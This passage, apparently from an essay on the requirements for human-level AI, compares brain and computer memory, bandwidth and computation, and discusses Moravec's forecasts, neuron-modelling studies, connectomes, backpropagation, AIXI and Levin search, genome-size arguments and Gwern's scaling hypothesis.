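A machine also has to read its storage quickly enough to use it. A hard disk reads roughly 250 megabytes a second, so four disks in parallel would take about a day to read 88 terabytes. Graphics cards, which run most neural networks, are much faster. The Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, reads its memory at 10^12 bytes a second. At that rate, reading 88 terabytes would take 88 seconds. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token, so a model of that size would produce one token every minute and a half, whereas people say two or three words a second.

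The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so holding 88 terabytes would take nearly 3,700 cards. Each card would read only its own share, so together they could read it all in 24 milliseconds. The cards would cost almost $6 million at the launch price of $1,599 each, and they would have to exchange their results quickly. Speed is therefore limited more by money and engineering than by anything fundamental.

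A computer has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. The brain largely avoids this step because a synapse stores its strength and applies it to signals in the same place. Jacob Cannell, quoted by Byrnes, says that graphics cards in about 2022 could do up to 10^15 simple operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes. Companies partly get around this limit by serving many users at once, so that each time a card fetches a parameter, it can use it for many conversations. A machine following a single train of thought can't save time this way.

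Byrnes doesn't think this would stop one card from running a human-level machine. If an adult's knowledge fits in ten gigabytes, as he first estimated, the card could read all of it 100 times a second. At his corrected limit of 100 gigabytes, the rate would drop to ten times a second, though the knowledge would no longer fit on the card.

Byrnes also argues that most memories are inactive at any given moment. In his example, Alice asks Bob what a painting reminds him of. Bob has no idea until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the resemblance at once. If Bob's brain had compared the painting with everything he had ever seen, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that the brain probably uses a memory in thinking only if it was active recently or some current thought points to it.

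Byrnes guesses that a typical synapse receives a signal once every ten seconds. If a machine read a synapse's strength only when a signal arrived, it would have to read roughly 8.8 terabytes a second, about as much as nine cards can. Mixture-of-experts models already work a little like this, leaving most of their parameters idle for any one token, although they still have to select which ones to use.

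But an idle memory has to be ready when it is needed. If finding it takes a day of searching a slow disk, it is of little use in a conversation. Byrnes admits that how much a machine could leave idle depends on algorithms that nobody has invented yet.

### Moravec's forecast

In late 1997 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted when cheap computers would have the speed and memory of a human brain. He expected intelligent software to follow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he based his estimate of the brain's speed on the retina, which detects edges and motion. Robot vision programs needed about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to do a similar job. He estimated that the whole brain was 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

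For memory, he allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The total is 100 terabytes, close to the estimate of 88 terabytes. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach these figures in the 2020s.

Moravec expected software to follow hardware because it had done so in his own field. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers kept buying cheaper machines, so theirs stayed at about 1 MIPS and progress was poor. Their computers then improved to 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognize speech, read print and steer cars across the country. Moravec also argued that evolution had produced intelligence by trial and error in small steps, so engineers could do the same. They would train programs on powerful computers and copy the results to cheap ones, much as AI companies do now.

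In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked examples that suited him. Hanson pointed out that many researchers had avoided vision and speech because these obviously needed fast computers. They worked instead on problems where they thought they lacked knowledge, and where faster computers might not help. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec accepted that other shortages could become important if researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, but he thought that under the conditions of the time, computing power determined the rate of progress.

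Moravec thought human-level AI would require researchers as well as hardware. He calculated that a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for it in 20 years. Ten researchers with the same total budget could each have a supercomputer, and would have enough power in 14 years. But he doubted that ten people could do all the necessary trial and error in that time.

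John McCarthy, Moravec's former adviser, thought the field lacked ideas. According to Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were good enough, and joked that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". McCarthy argued in 2007 that when a computer needs an enormous amount of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His example was the board game Go, which computers still played very badly. He thought programs needed to divide the board into smaller positions and analyse those separately, as people do. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players using neural networks, search and a great deal of computation, though its programmers hadn't built in a way to divide the board like that.

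Moravec's forecast of computing power was very good. The RTX 4090 does 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second, only slightly short of his target, and its successor passed 10^14 in 2025 at a list price of $1,999. (His earlier forecasts were much less successful. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he had suggested that machines might match people within about a decade, and his estimate of the power required later rose a hundredfold.)

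His forecast of memory has been much less accurate. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about a four-thousandth of the 100 terabytes he thought necessary. He expected computers to keep having about one byte of memory for each instruction they could perform per second, as they always had. The card has one byte for every 3,500 operations per second. Adding 100 terabytes of hard disks would be fairly cheap, but they would be far too slow to replace the card's own memory.

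A home computer with one of these cards can run a language model that writes fluently and solves hard problems, but it can't do the full range of human intellectual work. This doesn't refute Moravec, because the decade isn't over and cheap machines still lack the memory he specified. Supercomputers are a better test of whether his two figures are sufficient, because they reached both long ago. By 2009, Jaguar, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, could do more than 10^15 calculations a second and had about 300 terabytes of memory. Nobody had a program that would make it intelligent, and scientists used it to simulate the climate and other physical systems.

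Moravec could reply that hardly any AI researchers had access to such a machine. He had predicted that supercomputers would be used for physical simulations, and that AI would have to wait for cheaper hardware. AI advanced quickly after 2012, when researchers began training networks on graphics cards. So he seems to have been right that cheap computing power would speed up the search for methods, though that power was of no use until someone found them.

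McCarthy's belief that the computers of 1977 were fast enough is harder to test, because it depends on ideas that nobody has had. The Cray-1, one of the fastest machines of the time, did about 160 million calculations a second and had 8 megabytes of main memory. A network with a billion parameters, the size of Karpathy's proposed cognitive core, would take more than 12 seconds per token at that speed and wouldn't fit in memory. Even the 125 megabytes that Landauer thought an adult remembers would have had to be stored on disk. If McCarthy was right, there must be ways of thinking that need far less computation and memory than anything researchers know how to build today.

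## Does a machine have to compute as the brain does?

Some critics say that a machine's storage capacity is irrelevant unless the machine computes the way a brain does, and that comparing synapses with parameters is a waste of time.

Turing cared about what the brain computes, not what it is made of. In 1952 he said he was not interested in the fact that the brain "has the consistency of cold porridge", a remark quoted in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021). But a critic can agree that the material doesn't matter and still insist that a machine needs the brain's neurons, or the way they learn, so anyone who says a machine must "replicate" the brain needs to specify which features they mean.

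David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, wrote in a 1982 book that one can describe any information-processing machine at three levels. He used a cash register as an example. The computational level is what the machine computes and why. The register adds prices because the customer owes the total. The algorithmic level is how it represents the numbers and what steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying. The implementation level is what physically carries out those steps, which could be gears, transistors or a shopkeeper with a pencil. Different algorithms can produce the same total, and different physical systems can run the same algorithm.

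A machine could therefore replicate the brain's abilities, its learning algorithm or its biology. A human-level machine must replicate the abilities, since by definition it can do the intellectual work people do. The dispute is over whether it must also replicate the learning algorithm, or even the biological detail.

### Imitating one neuron

The first argument for biological detail is that a neuron is much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how large a network of these units must be to imitate one cortical neuron.

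They used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron from a rat's cortex. They sent it random patterns of input, recorded when it fired, and trained networks to predict its firing, millisecond by millisecond, from the same input. They first tried this on a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit (one between input and output) imitated it almost perfectly.

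Imitating the detailed neuron took a network of seven layers with 128 units each, about 900 units in all. Given one moment when the neuron fired and one when it didn't, the network gave the first a higher probability of firing 99.1 per cent of the time. In the version published in 2021, the researchers put the necessary depth at five to eight layers. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, proteins at the synapses whose effect depends on the voltage around them, so the influence of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. Without these receptors, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

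If every neuron does the work of 900 units, comparing synapses with parameters badly understates the brain. But that figure depends heavily on the type of network used to imitate the neuron. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial neuron with several internal memories that fade at different speeds. It predicted the firing of the same simulated cell about as well with 53,000 parameters, and a version that first grouped neighbouring inputs, as a dendrite's branches do, needed only 8,000. The simulated cell had 1,278 inputs, so the number of parameters per input fell from about 7,200 to about six.

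In an online discussion, *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, readers also objected that nobody had run the test in reverse, to see how many biological neurons it takes to imitate an artificial unit. That number might also be large, because any system is better at being itself than at imitating another. Nor had anyone checked whether a thousand neurons together would need a thousand times as many units as one. Readers also argued that a system can be hard to simulate without computing anything useful. Predicting exactly where a falling leaf will land takes a great deal of calculation, even though the leaf isn't a computer. Similarly, an accurate model of a transistor has 22 parameters, although the transistor only switches on and off in a digital chip.

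One participant pointed out that the experiment could also understate the complexity, because the target was itself simplified, leaving out changes in gene expression, for example. So a cortical neuron is certainly more complicated than an artificial unit, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the extra complexity matters for intelligence.

### The worm

Critics also point to *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published a nearly complete map of its wiring in 1986. Others later filled a large gap in the map, but according to *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, researchers still can't predict from the wiring how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

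Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found part of the reason. They engineered worms so that a beam of light could activate one neuron at a time, while a microscope recorded which others responded. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. Only 6 per cent passed their strict test for a reliable response.

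They then compared the results with a model based on the wiring, which did worse than guessing the average response for every pair. Adjusting the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, improved the match, but it was still poor. Some neurons affected others without a direct connection, by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue. In mutant worms with a defect in this kind of signalling, the wiring predicted responses somewhat better.

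The worm is good evidence that copying a nervous system takes more than a wiring diagram. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because a machine could match an animal's abilities without copying its nervous system. Steven Byrnes even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be much easier to work out than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he argues that any quirk of a worm's neurons might be an accident, or might help the worm survive a situation that comes up once in five generations. Human intelligence is a more definite target, because we know it includes holding conversations and inventing technology.

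### What newer maps have made possible

A fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, yet a simple model of its brain has been more successful. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built the model from a map of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires at a threshold. Apart from the wiring, the model included only which chemical each neuron uses to signal.

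When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would set off the motor neurons for feeding, and the team confirmed this by activating those neurons with light in living flies. The model also did well on the circuit for grooming the antennae. So a model can leave out most of a neuron's biology and still predict some behaviour, though feeding and grooming are much closer to reflexes than to learning or reasoning.

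The largest mammalian study of this kind is MICrONS, which mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project recorded more than 70,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue, which contained about 500 million synapses. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to be connected, in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that another team trained on the recordings to predict how the neurons respond.

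A model can predict a system's responses without reproducing what causes them. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it only matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If the model were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, while an emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

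Nobody knows which biological details an emulation needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. Mapping neurons is also expensive, although the cost has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. If human-level intelligence required a copy of the brain's biology, it would probably be a long way off.

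### Simulating a calculator

Byrnes thinks that copying the brain's biology would be a wasteful way to get its intelligence. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. Both ways give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly more computation.

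He later added a real example, the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly on a modern PC struggled to reach full speed at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the console's clock speed. In the 1990s, less faithful imitations had run well on 25-megahertz PCs, though some games needed special fixes.

The calculator is an easy case because everyone knows what it computes, while nobody can say nearly as precisely what the cortex computes. Byrnes argues that the useful part of what a brain circuit does can't be very complicated, even if its mechanism is. For example, about thirty neurons in a lobster generate a rhythm that drives its stomach. Researchers have known the wiring for decades and still can't fully explain how it works, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. Byrnes expects the same to hold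 for the cortex, though he is less confident about the brainstem, where evolution may have built in responses that have no simple explanation. The lobster example shows that a function can be much simpler than its mechanism, but we would still have to work out which function to program for the cortex.

Estimates of how much computing power the brain's work requires depend on the same question. Joe Carlsmith made the best-known one in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. He assumed that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and that each receives between one signal every ten seconds and one a second. That gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each, for a total of

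10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

Carlsmith thought that 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. About twelve RTX 4090 graphics cards can deliver that. He gave less than a 10 per cent chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 12 million of those cards.

Using Beniaguev and colleagues' network for each neuron could raise the estimate to about 1.8 × 10^21 operations a second. The network has 9.2 million parameters, each requiring roughly two operations a thousand times a second, and the brain has around 10^11 neurons. On the same assumptions, the 8,000-parameter model would need about 1.6 × 10^18. A better choice of network therefore cut the computation more than a thousandfold, although the neuron being modelled was no simpler.

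Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge to find out how many are enough to build another. The count doesn't show the smallest number that would work. His estimate also can't show whether biological detail is necessary, because he had to assume that a short calculation can replace most of it. He consulted more than thirty experts and still considered the science far from settled.

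### Does the brain use backpropagation?

Even if a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's biology, it might still need the brain's learning algorithm. Nearly all large neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts that parameter accordingly.

A tiny network might have an input, one unit in the middle and an output. If the input is 2 and the first weight is 3, the middle unit passes on 6. The second weight is 0.5, so the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the output is too low by 2.

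A small increase in the second weight raises the output by six times as much, because that weight multiplies 6. A small increase in the first weight raises the middle unit's value by twice as much, but the second weight halves that effect, so the output rises by the same amount as the first weight. Training changes each weight by the product of its effect on the output, the error and a small step size, here 0.01. The second weight rises by 6 × 2 × 0.01, to 0.62, and the first by 1 × 2 × 0.01, to 3.02. The output is now 2 × 3.02 × 0.62, or about 3.74, which is closer to 5.

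In a large network, the computer starts with the error at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, multiplying by the weights that the signals passed through on the way forward. A single backward pass gives a correction for every parameter, even if there are a trillion.

Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do exactly this. Correcting the first weight in the example required knowing the second, but a synapse carries signals in one direction, and a neuron has no known way to detect the strength of synapses further along. The network also has to store each unit's value until the correction arrives, while in a brain new signals keep coming in. For tasks that unfold over time, such as following a tune, the usual method works backward through the whole sequence. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, argued as early as 1989 that backpropagation was unrealistic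 as a theory of the brain.

Researchers have proposed several ways for a brain to get a similar result. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent errors back through fixed random weights instead of the forward weights. Their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually changed until the random feedback pushed them in roughly the right direction. In 2018 a team that included Lillicrap and Geoffrey Hinton found that this method did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Other researchers then came close to backpropagation's results by giving each feedback connection the same sign as the matching forward connection, but not the same strength.

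Predictive coding avoids the separate backward pass. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and each synapse changes according to the prediction error at its own location. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that under certain conditions this produces nearly the same corrections as backpropagation. Lillicrap, Hinton and others suggested in 2020 that feedback in the cortex nudges neurons towards better activity, and that the size of the nudge serves as the error. These ideas make it plausible that the brain approximates backpropagation, but no experiment has shown that it does.

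If the brain approximates backpropagation, machines already have something close to its learning algorithm. If it doesn't, what trained networks can do is evidence that a different algorithm works too. Critics would have the strongest case if the brain's algorithm could do something backpropagation can't, such as learn from very few examples.

### Do language models resemble the brain?

Two systems can learn in different ways and still end up with similar representations, the patterns of activity that stand for words, sounds or images. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people's brains as they read or listened to language. They gave the models the same text, fitted weighted sums of each model's internal numbers to part of the brain data, and used those sums to predict the rest. On some of the recordings, the best models predicted nearly all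 the activity that could be predicted given the noise in the measurements. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better.

Studies of hearing have had similar results. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* reports that networks trained only to recognize speech could predict when neurons in squirrel monkeys fired, in intervals as short as 20 milliseconds. At most recording sites, the networks predicted firing better than models based on the sound's frequencies did.

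The main criticism is that a model may predict brain activity well for reasons that have little to do with language. In 2024, Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings from the 2021 study. Brain activity changes slowly, so two measurements taken close together look alike whatever the person is reading. The original method often put one in the fitting data and the other in the test data. With the data split this way, a trivial model based only on the time between measurements did better than the language models. In one set of recordings, sentence length and position in the passage explained all of the apparent success of untrained language models. Those two factors and the meanings of individual words explained most of the success of trained ones.

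So the similarity is probably real but smaller than the early scores suggested, and it doesn't show that the two systems compute the same way. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* called it uncontroversial that language models and the brain's language areas use versions of the same circuit. Byrnes replied by listing researchers he was fairly sure would disagree, including the psychologist Steven Pinker.

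### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton spent much of his career trying to understand the brain by building neural networks, and he long believed that making networks more like brains would improve them. He told an audience at University College Dublin that he had stopped believing this, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*. He thought it quite possible that machines would become smarter than people before anyone understood the brain.

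His reasons include how densely networks store knowledge and the ability of a network's copies to share what they learn. A thousand copies can each read different text, then average the changes to their parameters, so each learns from what the others read. This works because the copies are identical. No two brains have the same wiring, so one person's synapse strengths would be useless to another, and people have to teach each other through language. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each come to 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which would take about 50,000 years to send at the typist's ten bits a second. Much of what the copies exchange is redundant, but sending even a thousandth of it would take about fifty years.

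Hinton accepts that the brain uses far less energy than digital computers do. He thinks this made biological computation good for evolution, but that digital computation is better if the energy is available.

These are good reasons to think that imitating the brain more closely could lose real advantages. But they don't show that today's networks have everything they need, because a machine that can be copied exactly and can share what it learns could still lack some method the brain uses.

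### What machines have done without copying the brain

The claim that a machine must compute as the brain does can be tested one ability at a time. If a machine built on other principles has an ability, that ability doesn't require the brain's way of computing.

By that test, the claim is already false for much intellectual work. Machines play chess and Go better than any person. Language models write fluently, translate, recall more facts than anyone could and solve competition mathematics problems. They don't simulate NMDA receptors or drifting chemicals, and their designers didn't work from a wiring map. A typical language model can also refer directly to every one of the thousands of words in front of it, in their exact order, when it picks the next word, which people reading a long document can't do.

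A critic could reply that training may have reproduced the brain's methods without anyone intending it. The similar representations give this some support. If so, engineers can replicate the brain's way of computing without knowing what it is, and the requirement that a machine compute as the brain does is no longer much of an obstacle.

Machines may still have to compute as the brain does to gain abilities they don't have yet. Continual learning, at which GPT-5 did badly, may depend on something about how brains learn, or engineers may find another way to achieve it, as they did with chess. The failure of one artificial method doesn't show that only the brain's method would work.

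## The argument that the core algorithms are already known

People who say that researchers already know the core algorithms may mean that the algorithms are simple, that someone has found them, or that somebody could afford to run them. A simple, known algorithm can still be useless. For example, a schoolchild can try to factor a number by dividing it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, but a number with 600 digits might take 10^300 divisions. There can also be simple algorithms that nobody has found yet. Size is the main obstacle to human-level intelligence only if researchers have found good enough algorithms and can afford to run them.

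### Trying every program

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict a sequence without knowing anything about its source. His method uses a programming language in which every program is a string of bits. It takes every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next item, it adds up the weights of the programs that output each possible item next.

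Suppose the data are 01010101. A 20-bit program might print 01 for ever, while a 30-bit program might print 01 four times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only candidates, the probability that the next digit is 0 would be 99.9 per cent.

This method needs very little experience. Suppose a program of n bits generates the data and chance plays no part. Each time the method predicts the wrong digit, programs with at least half the remaining weight are wrong too and drop out. The weights add up to at most one at the start (as long as no program in the language is the beginning of another), so after m mistakes at most 2^−m is left. The correct program never drops out, and its weight is 2^−n, so the method can't make more than n mistakes. When chance does play a part, the probabilities it assigns still converge on the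 correct ones if a computer could calculate the correct ones, according to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015).

No computer can carry out the method. Finding the programs that fit the data means running all of them, and some will run forever without printing another digit. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always determine whether a program will stop.

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) combined it with decision theory to produce AIXI, an imaginary agent that acts to earn rewards. AIXI treats every program that fits its history as a possible description of its world and weights the programs as Solomonoff did. It then picks the action with the highest average reward.

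For example, suppose only two programs fit everything that has happened so far. In the shorter one, pulling a left lever earns one point and pulling a right lever earns nothing. In the other, which is two bits longer, the left lever earns nothing and the right one earns three points. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. The left lever is worth 0.8 points on average and the right one 0.6, so AIXI pulls the left. The full calculation also includes the rewards from all of AIXI's later choices, and therefore the value of learning which program is correct.

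Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but no computer can run it either. He therefore designed a limited version that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. This version takes about t × 2^l steps. If l is 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of text, 2^l is about 10^301.

*A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) suggests that a computer could still approximate AIXI given more and more time. But *On the Computability of AIXI* had already proved that no procedure can produce a series of guesses that always settles on AIXI's exact choices. Such a procedure does exist for an agent that accepts slightly less than the best possible reward, though nobody can say in advance how long its guesses will take to settle.

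The choice of programming language also matters. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen language could make AIXI expect endless punishment for departing from one dull routine. It would then never try anything else, and so never discover its mistake. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to choose a sensible language.

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, is a general way to solve problems whose answers are easy to check. Someone who has two programs for a problem and doesn't know which is faster can run both at once and stop when either finds the answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster program alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains Levin search as the same trick applied to every possible program, with a check on each answer.

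The search proceeds in rounds, and a program of n bits gets a 2^−n share of the steps in each round. In a round of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps, a 10-bit program runs for one, and longer programs don't run. If no program produces a correct answer, the next round is twice as long.

*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that Levin search is as fast as the best program for the problem, apart from a factor of 2^n, where n is that program's length in bits. For a 100-bit program, or about 12 characters, this factor is roughly 10^30. If that program would solve the problem in a millionth of a second, Levin search could take about three million times the age of the universe. Hutter later devised a method that cuts the factor to five for a broad class of problems. But it also has to search through mathematical proofs, which adds a fixed delay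 that may be huge, according to *The New AI*.

The need to check answers quickly is a further obstacle. Multiplying two proposed factors shows at once whether they are right, but nobody has a quick test of whether a program can learn and do the range of work that people do. Even the imitation game takes a human interrogator five minutes. Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed more practical forms of Levin search that start with easy problems and reuse parts of earlier solutions, but someone must first find a suitable series of problems.

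Evolution is the only search known to have produced human-level intelligence. It makes random changes to organisms and keeps the ones that reproduce, which is as simple as any algorithm in this argument. But Ajeya Cotra estimated in 2020 that repeating the evolution of nervous systems would take about 10^41 operations, which would take twelve million RTX 4090 cards about three trillion years. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Turing hoped that an experimenter could search much faster than evolution, but the experimenter would then no longer be relying on the method that is known to have worked.

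Evolution's success also doesn't show that the search was easy. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that even if intelligent life arose on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wondered how easily it evolves would be living on one of those planets.

All these methods support the claim that a general algorithm can be simple and known. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern, an independent writer who thinks scaling will probably work, accepts that AIXI and similar algorithms solve AI in theory but says they need "computers bigger than the universe". Building a machine large enough to run them is hopeless, so they don't show whether today's practical methods are good enough.

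### What fits in a genome

A different argument starts from how little information it takes to build a brain. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, so it takes two bits to store. The whole genome therefore takes at most 775 megabytes, which includes the instructions for the rest of the body.

The synapses of the cortex could hold 88 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much as the genome. The genome has only one bit for every 24,000 or so cortical synapses, so it can't specify the strength of each one. It must contain rules for growing synapses and changing them with experience. The argument is that if those rules take up less than a gigabyte, the brain's learning algorithm can't be very complicated.

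John Carmack, the programmer behind the video game *Doom*, made this argument in early 2023 after founding an AI company. In *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview with Dallas Innovates, he said that the brain's share of the genome was perhaps 40 megabytes, and not tightly coded. He expected the program for a generally intelligent machine to take a few tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for one person to write, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome web browser.

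But the genome leaves room for a much longer program than that. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes is a million lines. The whole genome could hold six times what Landauer thought an adult remembers, so it isn't obviously Turing's "rather little mechanism". Existing AI programs are more direct evidence for Carmack's view. He said the core code of GPT-3 and of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was only thousands of lines long, though both rely on a lot of supporting software.

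The cortex also seems to rely on a few general rules. Most of the neocortex has six layers with similar kinds of neurons, whether it handles sight, touch or language, and a mouse's cortex follows much the same plan. Mriganka Sur and colleagues rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. Neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, much as neurons in the visual cortex do. In 2000 the team reported that the ferrets responded to light through this pathway as if they saw it.

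If the same tissue can learn to hear or to see, its learning algorithm is probably quite general. Human brains also roughly tripled in size over about three million years, which is a short time for a new way of learning to evolve. Gwern says the human brain is much like a scaled-up primate brain, and he expects large neural networks to be scaled-up versions of small ones.

The similarity has limits, however. The rewired ferrets' maps of angles were less orderly than normal ones. Areas of the cortex differ in how densely their neurons are packed and what those neurons connect to, and the rest of the brain is much less uniform than the cortex. A learning algorithm that works well with the brain's particular wiring and inborn drives might do badly without them.

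The larger problem is that a short description can be very hard to find. A 100-bit password takes up 12 characters, but someone guessing it faces 10^30 possibilities. Scientific ideas differ from passwords in that a partly right idea often gives partly right results. Still, the formula for attention, a method central to today's language models, fits on one line, and researchers didn't build a language model almost entirely around it until 2017.

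Evolution may also have tuned the brain heavily. Forty megabytes is 320 million bits, which leaves room for many settings that could have taken hundreds of millions of years to get right. Crows and octopuses evolved intelligence separately from mammals, which gives some reason to doubt that the tuning has to be so exact. But neither can do human-level work, so they don't show that the last part of evolution's search was easy. The genome and the cortex are good evidence that the brain's learning algorithm is fairly simple, but not that anyone knows what it is.

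### The parts in use today

The strongest reason to think researchers have the right algorithms is how much their machines can already do. Most of these machines rely on attention, reinforcement learning and gradient descent, which uses backpropagation to correct a model's parameters repeatedly.

Attention lets a network weight each part of its input by its relevance to the part it is processing. In the sentence "The dog wanted its dinner because it was hungry", when the network processes the word "it", it scores each earlier word by comparing a list of numbers for that word with a list for "it". If "dog" scores 3, "dinner" scores 1, and we ignore the rest, the network raises e, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 20.1 and 2.7. It then passes on a mixture of information in that proportion, 88 per cent about the dog and 12 per cent about the dinner. Gradient descent sets the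 parameters that produce the lists, so nobody writes rules for pronouns. The same calculation works on pieces of pictures or sound.

Gwern wrote his essay after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. He defined the strong scaling hypothesis as the view that once researchers find an architecture that works at any size, such as attention, they can simply train ever larger networks. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on enough varied data. He contrasted this with a weak scaling hypothesis, which he attributed to DeepMind. It holds that researchers can scale up each part of an intelligent system but still have to invent the parts one at a time, roughly as if copying a mammal's brain module by module.

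Gwern explained how just predicting text could lead to reasoning. A model that knows nothing needs 8 bits to record each character. Learning how common the letters and spaces are brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning words brings it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. By then it has learned the easy patterns, and each further skill saves very little. Always getting "he" and "she" right, for instance, saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People need only about 0.7 bits, and a model can close the remaining gap only by avoiding mistakes such as writing that ice cream melts in a freezer, or that a character who died ten sentences ago is alive. Gwern concluded that perfect prediction would require real understanding.

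Gwern said this argument had never convinced him on its own. It shows that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but so would AIXI, a theoretical agent that cannot be computed. In practice, training might need more text than exists or impossibly large models, or the models might go on memorizing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed his mind. It had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2 and used an architecture from 2018, but it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions, which nobody had designed it to do. When Gwern first became interested in AI in 2004, he was very sceptical of scaling, and there were no general algorithms that improved just by getting more computing power. He later wrote, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come".

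This argument is better than the others because it concerns an algorithm that people can run. It was less clear whether they could afford to keep scaling it. Gwern used a formula from OpenAI's results, in which GPT-3's prediction error is proportional to the amount of computation raised to the power of −0.048. Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the error by about 10 per cent, and halving the error takes nearly two million times as much. Small reductions might still bring large gains in ability, as Gwern's account of the last few hundredths of a bit suggests, but the formula doesn't predict those gains. Gwern said he didn't know what larger models would learn, and he knew of nobody who did.

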